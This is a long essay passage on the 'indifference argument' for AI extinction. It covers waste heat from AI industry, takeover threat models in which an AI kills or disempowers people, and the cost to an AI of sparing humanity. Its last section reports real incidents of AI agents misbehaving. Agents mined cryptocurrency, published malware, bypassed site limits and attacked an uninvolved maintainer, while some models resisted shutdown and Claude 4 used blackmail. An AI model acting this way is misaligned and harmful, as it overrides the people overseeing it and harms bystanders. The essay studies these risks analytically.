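Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Yudkowsky raised the danger from this heat in a 2025 episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom*. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him as saying that if an AI kept building fusion plants and computing centres, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

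Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, provide a simple model for checking this. They wanted to know how long a civilisation on an Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use before it made the planet uninhabitable. Averaged over day and night and over the whole surface, the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts altogether. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which is 0.04 watts per square metre. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the warming is:

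ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (about 15 °C). F is the absorbed sunlight and Q is the waste heat, both in watts per square metre.

An industry that used energy equal to 10% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would use about 600 times as much as humanity does now, a little over nine doublings. The formula gives 7 °C of warming for that industry and 54 °C for one that used as much energy as the Earth absorbs. Some calculations start instead from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, and get 6 °C and 48 °C.

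The table shows how much energy use it would take to reach three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam draw from earlier research.

| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 9% | 510 times | 9 | If it happened quickly, biodiversity could collapse worldwide |
| 12 °C | 18% | 1,050 times | 10 | Large areas could become too hot for people to live in |
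| 42 °C | 72% | 4,300 times | 12 | The Earth could start to lose its water |

With 12 °C of warming, some people could probably survive near the poles or in cooled buildings. With 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C, and nobody could live for long without machines to keep them cool. Energy use would only have to double about twice to go from the first level to the second. That would take about seventy years if energy use grew by 2% a year, roughly its average since industrialisation, but two months if an AI's industry doubled every month.

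The model treats the Earth as having one temperature everywhere and assumes that the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay the same. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre. The formula gives 1.2 °C of warming for this, but climate scientists expect about 3 °C. If the same ratio held for waste heat, the 7 °C would become about 17 °C. The ratio might not hold for so large a change, but the formula is more likely to understate the warming than to overstate it.

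However, the formula gives only the final temperature, not how long the Earth would take to reach it. Waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would take nearly two years to warm just the top 70 metres of the sea by 7 °C, even if none of it escaped. Land would warm sooner. MIRI writes that the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months once an AI was building self-replicating machinery. For heat alone to do this, the industry would have to generate about as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. To grow that large within three months, it would have to double about every week. Some microorganisms multiply much faster than that, but no factory comes close. The claim therefore depends on the AI having machinery that copies itself almost as easily as living things do.

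How much an AI heated the Earth would also depend on its source of energy. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam's model, ideal black panels would add only about 30% as much heat as fusion plants supplying the same power. An AI that relied on solar panels on the ground would run out of land before it overheated the planet. One that built its power plants in space and used the energy there would add almost no heat to the Earth.

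Overheating the Earth would not necessarily make the AI stop. Computer chips commonly run at 60 °C or more, so 12 °C of warming would make them harder to cool but wouldn't stop them from working.

### Removing people as a threat

People would probably fight back if machines covered their fields or heated their air. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects such resistance, so he thinks explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people passively. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it most likely that an AI would consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process, according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* from If Anyone Builds It. Both views can be true if people become obstacles by resisting. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some people turn to violent protest to regain control of the political system, and the machines kill them as pests.

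An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have little reason to leave "clever antagonists" alive, since killing people would be much easier than monitoring them everywhere, forever, while they tried to evade it.

Bales suggests that an AI might only have to take the milder step of restricting people's access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Restricting access to superintelligence seems feasible, at least at first, because building one takes enormous numbers of chips and only a few factories make the best ones. An AI that controlled those factories and the large data centres would have removed most of the danger. But software gets more efficient, so people might eventually be able to build a rival with the chips they had left. How dangerous that would be to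 the AI depends on how far ahead it was by then. A rival built in a basement twenty years later might pose no threat to an AI that already ran factories across the solar system.

Bales also points out that an AI would gain from controlling people only while its abilities lay in a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker AI couldn't control them, and a much stronger one would neither fear them nor need their labour. Similarly, an AI would have the strongest reason to kill people because they threatened it around the time of its takeover, when it could win but might still lose. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. Greenblatt adds that an AI might have a reason to kill fewer people if it needed human allies for a while.

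Even an AI that feared humans would build a rival superintelligence wouldn't need to kill everyone. Fishing villages on a remote island can't build one, and neither could most countries without electricity grids and chip supplies. Fear of a rival is therefore a better reason to destroy industrial civilisation than to hunt down all the survivors. An AI might still kill the survivors if doing so took almost no effort, for example if it had released a disease that spread by itself.

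Killing people deliberately in this way would still be indifference in the argument's sense. Critch and Tsimerman instead classify extinctions by intention, counting one as intentional if it began with an intent to kill, even if the original target was only part of the population. By that test, an AI that killed everyone to prevent a rival would have done so intentionally. The killing could be both indifferent and intentional, like the builder's poisoning of the ants in the electrical box.

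People cause confusion when they use "indifferent" to mean "not paying attention". In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that machines won't try to kill people, who will be too puny for them to consider. On Hard Fork, however, Yudkowsky said that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". An AI could ignore people completely at one stage and kill them for being dangerous at another, but it couldn't do both at once.

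People in the way of an AI's spreading industry can survive by moving, at least until there is nowhere left to go. If the AI is trying to eliminate them as a threat, moving doesn't help, but convincing it that they are harmless might. Neither approach would work against outright hostility. Greenblatt considers such hostility unlikely but possible, because training involves people so heavily that an AI could end up with strange preferences about them.

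### What happened to other species

People have already driven species extinct without hating them. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on sand dunes in San Francisco. The city spread over the dunes, and nobody has seen the butterfly alive since the early 1940s. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died out partly because it was in people's way. Farmers blamed thylacines for killing sheep, and Tasmania's government paid bounties for more than 2,000 of them. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936, two months after the government protected the species.

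People are much more adaptable than the Xerces blue butterfly, which could live only in one small area. Like rats, they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Rats have thrived despite centuries of poison and traps. But on the island of South Georgia, people eradicated them by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters to save the island's birds. Some members of an adaptable species may well survive the side effects of another species' activities, but a capable enough campaign to remove them might kill them all.

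People have also saved species. Only about twenty whooping cranes were left in the wild in 1941, and there are now several hundred. This is weak evidence that an indifferent AI would spare people, because the people who saved the cranes cared about them.

Many other animals survived although hardly anyone cared about them, partly because people had no use for some swamps and mountainsides, and partly because people also need breathable air, fresh water and a tolerable climate. An AI running on chips would need none of these to survive, so it could make the Earth far less habitable than people could without destroying themselves. The comparison with other species may therefore understate the danger.

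Some popular examples describe animals that were displaced but did not go extinct. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that greater intelligence let people replace chimpanzees and other animals, but a few hundred thousand chimpanzees still live in the wild. MIRI notes that people replaced horses with cars and turned surplus horses into glue. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. MIRI attributes the survival of the rest to people's sentimental attachment to them, which an indifferent AI would not feel toward humans.

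### Extinction and disempowerment

Humanity could survive as chimpanzees have, with no say in what happens to most of the world. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, which could occur together or separately. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

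People could be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. This might happen if the AIs cared slightly about people, or if people had weapons destructive enough to make taking the Earth too risky. Such weapons would protect people even from an entirely indifferent AI, but only if they would still work after it attacked, so it still matters whether the AI could overpower humanity.

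Incapacitation depends less on an AI's power to control people. If an AI with unlimited goals takes nearly everything, people lose what they need to live even if it never gives them an order. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AIs are far more capable than people and pursue such goals, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that chance, the takeover itself for about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people for about 4. A commenter on Soares's essay likewise thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50% than 99%.

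Greenblatt expects everyone to die if AIs hold all the power and have no reason at all to keep people alive, most probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The 25% estimate is much lower because Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have at least a small reason to spare people (see "Whether an AI would spare people because sparing them is cheap").

Survivors would not necessarily be safe. Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions that affect it, and that disenfranchisement would remove this protection. An AI might leave a community alone for a century because it had no use for the valley where they lived, but the community could still die out if the AI later found a use for that land.

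## Whether an AI would spare people because sparing them is cheap

An AI with a use for everything might still leave people alone if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc about 6,400 km in radius (R), and at the Earth's distance sunlight has spread over a sphere about 150 million km in radius (d). The Earth therefore intercepts πR²/4πd² of the Sun's light, which is 4.5 × 10^−10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left the Earth its sunlight and collected the rest would have 99.99999995% of the Sun's output.

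People could survive on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of that sunlight. Crops turn only about 1% of the light that falls on them into food, so growing everyone's food would take about 1/2,000 of the sunlight.

If the AI could also reach other stars, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because it would have to build its industry without wrecking the places where they live. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year. During any delay, the AI would lose access to some galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light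 years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, or one part in 66 billion a month. Christiano's own estimate of what an AI would gain by killing people is between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

Let c be the share of everything it values that the AI gives up by sparing people, and let w be the value it places on their survival, measured on the same scale. The AI spares them if:

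w > c

An AI could be much less kind than people are and still let them live. If c is one part in 66 billion, an AI that cared about people a billionth as much as about everything else would care 66 times as much as it needed to in order to spare them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or on protecting the environment.

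### An agent that gives people no weight

If w is exactly zero, the AI won't give up any resources to spare people. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, then $170 billion. One part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. He could spend it on an expensive biscuit "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune.

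*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a more everyday example. Most people could easily afford to buy enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but don't.

Soares's post describes how an indifferent AI might take even the 2.2-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. It might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all the light, and Soares writes that the biosphere would then freeze. The Earth might stay warm instead, because collectors inside its orbit would give off the captured energy as heat, and it could receive about as much energy in infrared as it now does in light. But plants can't grow on infrared, so crops would fail either way. Leaving a gap for the Earth would also take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the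 Earth, so they would keep drifting across the gap, and the AI would have to aim their waste heat somewhere else.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that anyone who expects people to survive because space is big must also assume that the AI would care about them at least slightly or have something to gain from keeping them alive.

Christiano doesn't dispute that. He objects that Soares argues at length about an AI with no concern for people and says very little about whether a real one would have some. When the AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against their survival outweighs anything it could gain from their resources.

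### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky gives one reason to think that few AIs would care even slightly about people. Even if the billionaire Bernard Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before paying for three billion things, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on. By the same reasoning, an AI with a billion stray preferences probably wouldn't have one for human survival.

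Training doesn't pick preferences at random, and a language model is unusually likely to have some preference about the people who made it. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways and that there are many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept putting the probability of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. But in a reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". Such an AI might still replace people with an improved copy, which Soares counts as killing them. Similarly, people who set out to preserve the environment might end up changing it a great deal, for instance to stop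 wild animals from suffering.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, lists many ways that an AI caring a little about people could go wrong. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. The page concludes that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

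As with Yudkowsky's fragility thesis, most of this list concerns how good the future would be, not whether anyone would survive. People would survive under the values of the 2020s, and most would survive in a world that indulged their spite as well as their kindness. But the wish for destruction and the nematode paradise could kill everyone. The list therefore supports the claim that slight concern would leave people disempowered more strongly than the claim that it would leave them extinct.

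A reader's comment under Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research shows how an AI could value people's lives and give them almost nothing else. Suppose an AI counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 point, each star it uses itself as a gain of 1,000, and each star it hands over to people as a gain of 10. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. But it would lose 990 points by handing over a star it could use, so it would never do that, and people would survive with no share in anything beyond their own planet.

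The same reader gives an AI like this a probability of about 1%. On this view, developers who could make an AI care about living people in particular would probably have succeeded well enough to prevent a takeover. If a takeover happened anyway, any slight concern the AI had would nearly always be for something that took fewer resources to satisfy, such as crude simulated people who praise the AI all day. This is the best argument against Christiano's position, because it explains why a takeover would be evidence that the AI doesn't care. But it relies on concern for people being all or nothing. A person can care about others enough not to kill them for no reason and still cheat them out of everything they own, and training could produce an AI like that too.

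Another commenter argued that the argument's advocates shouldn't predict near-certain death unless they have good reasons for that particular claim, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares agreed that the post alone doesn't show that everyone would probably die, since that also requires the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Soares added that the question had not seemed worth much thought, because losing the long-run future would be a catastrophe whether or not people survived.

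### Whether people would be worth keeping

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if they were useful to it. One argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in 6 hours and fifteen buns in 4 hours, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

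The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will survive however little they earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that the principle shows who should do which task to maximise output, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* is more hopeful about people's work, and expects radiologists to concentrate on judgement while machines read routine scans. It also notes, however, that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

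A person's wage could fall too low to buy food. A person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, growing that much takes 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn the same sunlight into 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run two or three powerful AI chips all day. Once those chips can do more useful work than the person, the field is worth more to the AI with panels on it than with wheat. The AI would still gain by trading with a person who somehow stayed alive, as comparative advantage implies, but it would gain more by taking the field.

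Some economists who find comparative advantage reassuring accept this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes one defender who concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford food, but says governments would probably step in. That is a reasonable expectation while governments are in charge, but not once an AI has overpowered them.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* makes a better case for trade. It argues that trade creates value by matching what one side needs with what the other can do, and that people overlook this when they picture trade only as a swap of things with fixed values, which the stronger party could simply take. Ants, for example, could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and people would plausibly trade for that work. An AI might likewise find uses for humans that humans haven't thought of.

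Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people as soon as it could turn their matter into a better trading partner. People keep cows because they can't yet make anything more useful out of the same materials, and the number of cows may collapse if laboratory-grown meat becomes cheap. So trade with people would have to be worth more to the AI than both the resources needed to keep them and whatever could replace them. An AI able to build machines for any task would rarely find people the best choice.

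People have more leverage before such machines exist, because they run the power stations, mine the copper and replace the chips that fail. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. It couldn't spare only the engineers, because they depend on farmers, doctors and thousands of other suppliers. An AI therefore has a strong reason not to kill people until robots can maintain the whole supply chain, but one with long-term plans would work towards that point. Companies are already trying to automate the jobs in that supply chain for their own reasons.

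People might also be worth keeping for what an AI could learn from them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that the AI will know much more later than it does now, so it should avoid destroying anything it might turn out to want. Bringing humanity's ecosystem back could take more resources than preserving it, and the resurrected people would be less inclined to trust the AI. The argument has some force because an AI would give up so little by sparing people. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that living people would later prove to be worth a ten-thousandth of everything it valued, the expected gain from sparing them would be about seven times the loss from a month's delay.

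However, the AI may need only the information. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the book's website, suggests that it might store people's brains or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. With a good enough record, the AI would have much less reason to keep people alive, although if it were short of time, it might find leaving them alive easier than scanning all eight billion. If it wanted interesting minds to study, it could probably design ones more interesting than ours.

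### Other powerful agents who might care

An indifferent AI might spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. It could meet an alien civilisation that cares about species like humanity and is willing to trade resources for their survival. Greenblatt also takes acausal trade seriously. In such a trade, two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other reasons. In one of Christiano's examples, people who survived elsewhere run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and give resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

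Even a small chance of being tested could give the AI enough reason to spare people. If it believes that chance is one in a million, and the reward for sparing people is a thousandth of everything it values, then sparing them is worth a billionth of everything it values, 66 times as much as it would lose from the month's delay. There are obvious reasons for someone to want a civilisation to survive. The AI could just as easily imagine beings who would reward it for killing people, but Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would give up resources to have a powerless group killed, except to carry out a threat.

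All of this requires an AI that takes such speculative reasoning seriously. In one form of it, an agent cooperates because it expects similar agents elsewhere to do the same. Soares said this form had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever it was examined closely. The reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance at about 1% for trade with surviving humans elsewhere, who would be too few to offer much, and at 5–10% for trade with aliens. The aliens would have to care about losing humanity in particular, rather than accept a trillion other happy beings in exchange.

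Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Whether those people would have survived depends partly on the definition of survival. Soares says that most people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know whether it would leave them alone, not whether a copy of them might run in an alien zoo a billion years later.

### The cost of survival during a takeover

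The figure of one part in 66 billion applies to a patient AI that has already taken over. Before then, it has only the Earth's resources. The book's website suggests the AI might want to boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the Earth's matter into probes for other stars. Keeping people alive could also take far more of its resources in other circumstances.

| Circumstance | Cost of sparing people, as a share of what the AI could otherwise expect |
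|---|---|
| A patient AI delays its expansion by a month | 1 part in 66 billion |
| An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year delays by a month | 1 part in 114 |
| Sparing people lowers the chance of a successful takeover from 100% to 99% | 1 part in 100 |
| One of two equal AIs stops growing for a month while its rival doubles in size | 1 part in 3 |

The second row is Greenblatt's case of an "impatient" AI. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because much of what the AI gained would lose its value before the AI could use it, and an offer from people would look better by comparison. In the last row, the AI that stops growing ends up with a third of all resources instead of half. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than a single AI killing people for their resources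 because it doesn't care about them at all. The rivals could agree to spare people, which would only delay them, but each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

Soares expects one AI to win so quickly that any fight over resources would be short. This makes extinction through conflict between AIs less likely, and it also means an AI would give up less by sparing people. Christiano notes that, on MIRI's view of how fast an AI could advance, keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by only hours or days. If that view is right, even weaker concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare them.

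Greenblatt's estimates cover both parts of the dispute. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and defines extinction as the death of every person within 300 years as a result. People who agree to become digital minds don't count as dead. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because of other agents, at about 85%. If they have one, there is about a 20% chance that it isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are competing with each other, or never get round to it. People and organisations are often bad at looking after tiny priorities, even those that take little effort. The chance that the AIs have a small motive and that it is enough is therefore about 70%.

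Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive to spare people, enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it, and some chance that they don't want rapid growth. After allowing for these, the notes give a chance of about 25% that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. If the expansion doesn't kill everyone, the takeover still kills about a quarter of people on average. This is why Greenblatt considers mass death much more likely than extinction. A war or an engineered disease could kill billions and leave survivors, and an AI that had won would then have little reason to kill the rest.

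"Sparing people" could also mean much less than leaving them alone. Greenblatt thinks an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of all resources, but keeping people only as software might use a trillionth.

These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. In 2023 Greenblatt had put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, and lowered it after more thought. The result depends heavily on the first number, the 85% chance that the AIs have any reason to care. The reader who commented on the notes puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5% instead in Greenblatt's calculation leaves only a 10% chance that small motives exist and are sufficient. Whether someone expects most people to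 live or nearly everyone to die therefore depends mostly on whether they think an AI would care slightly or not at all, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate which is more likely.

Even if an AI were certain to care slightly about people, they could still die during its takeover. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects people to survive without power if AIs value their welfare even a little, and places the remaining risk of extinction in the transitional period. One commenter on Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources to run, so an AI wouldn't have to kill people to be safe from them. That is plausible once the AI has the guards. But sparing people during the takeover might lower its chance of winning by one percentage point. If it valued their survival a billionth as much as everything else it wanted, that concern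 would be ten million times too weak to save them.

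## What the behaviour of present AI agents shows

Researchers can't yet observe how a superintelligence would treat people, but they can observe AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Evidence for the indifference argument would include agents taking resources that nobody offered, resisting interruption for the sake of a task, or harming bystanders without wishing to. Agents that had the chance to do these things and held back would be evidence against it.

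The behaviour of present AI agents can show what sort of goals training produces and whether trained agents seek resources. The theorems about random goals can't establish either. But no present system is a superintelligence, so this evidence can't show whether an AI could overpower humanity, or whether anyone would survive if one did.

### Taking what nobody offered

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers on which an Alibaba-affiliated team was training an agent called ROME. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), they first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency,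 and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by a task.

The team describes such behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. "Side effects" seems right, but "instrumental" is doubtful, because the mining did not help with the tasks. The team doesn't report how often it happened, or any sign that the agent had a use for the money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called it a "side hustle", which implies a motive that nobody has demonstrated. Reinforcement learning makes an agent try many actions, and public code includes plenty of mining software, so ROME may have run some without any purpose. The episode is good evidence that an agent can take resources unprompted, but it provides little evidence of why ROME did so.

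Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected partners, had a clearer reason for seeking money. Its task was to retrieve hidden text in a simulated security exercise, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that the model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real company's database. The model tried to get money to pay for a phone number it needed along the way.

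Nobody had told the agent to seek money. It did so because money would help with its task, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. When the attempt failed, it found a free alternative and went on with the exercise. It apparently sought only enough money for the next step, whereas an agent that valued resources for their general usefulness might have kept looking.

Claude models have also taken smaller things without permission. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases from a report Anthropic published in October on unintended actions on live websites, some of them run by government agencies. When a university's online analysis tool gave Claude Mythos Preview an error, the model exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations there. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that people normally pay for. Anthropic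 described most of the behaviour as persistence, with Claude looking for a way round restrictions that kept it from completing a task. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. None of these models took more than its task called for, but each worked around other people's restrictions to complete it.

### Carrying on past a shutdown warning

An agent that can't finish its task once somebody turns it off has an instrumental reason to stay on, even if it has no wish to live. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen models would resist shutdown, in a study that Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines closely. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting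 if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

The dispute is about how the models interpreted their instructions. They were told to solve the problems, but not that shutdown mattered more. When a prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to comply even if this interrupted its work, resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction".

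Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions could remove the remaining resistance. It disappeared in three leading models when the strengthened request also told them to comply by asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models were told that the developers were shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing that, so the result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

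Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this supports the claim that future models would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to a catastrophe, which is the claim that matters for existential risk. Nobody stood to be harmed in the maths test, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

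These are good reasons for caution. But saying that the models were only trying to finish their work is a weak defence, because the indifference argument attributes the same motive to a superintelligence. The better defence is that the models put a clear order to stop ahead of the task, although Grok 4 needed a very emphatic one.

Thorstad describes another experiment, in which Claude 4 received fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has completely removed the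 behaviour from newer models.

On this account, Claude was playing a part it knew from stories, and the emails do resemble the opening of a thriller. A model that blackmails people because it learned to from fiction is still dangerous. But it hasn't worked out for itself that staying switched on would serve its goal, so the experiment gives little support to instrumental convergence. This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to train models on better examples.

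### The attack on an uninvolved programmer

The most troubling evidence concerns bystanders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute as counting 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

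In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm. According to reasoning quoted in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model at first ruled out one approach because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", but later concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

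In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what would have made the model stop. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the attack, replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model resume its task in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

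With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 already said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

They found those three runs concerning, but the model did not attack in the other 22. An explicit order not to attack cut the attack rate to 12%, while evidence that a real person would be harmed left it at 100%. In this setting, the model's conduct depended far more on what it had been forbidden to do than on what would happen to the maintainer.

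That comes close to indifference, but an agent with no concern for bystanders would not need excuses, and Mythos 5 kept producing them. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for a Claude coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider.

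Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic found the same bias in the malicious software incident. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work.

The excuses may mean that the model gave some weight to harming a real person, though not enough to stop, or they may only reflect a habit of producing reasoning that looks acceptable. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs more closely resemble the indifference that the argument describes.

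Two findings make Anthropic's models look less indifferent. When Anthropic replayed the malicious-software incident, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model of similar ability broke into outside systems but stopped immediately when it identified them as real. However, when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

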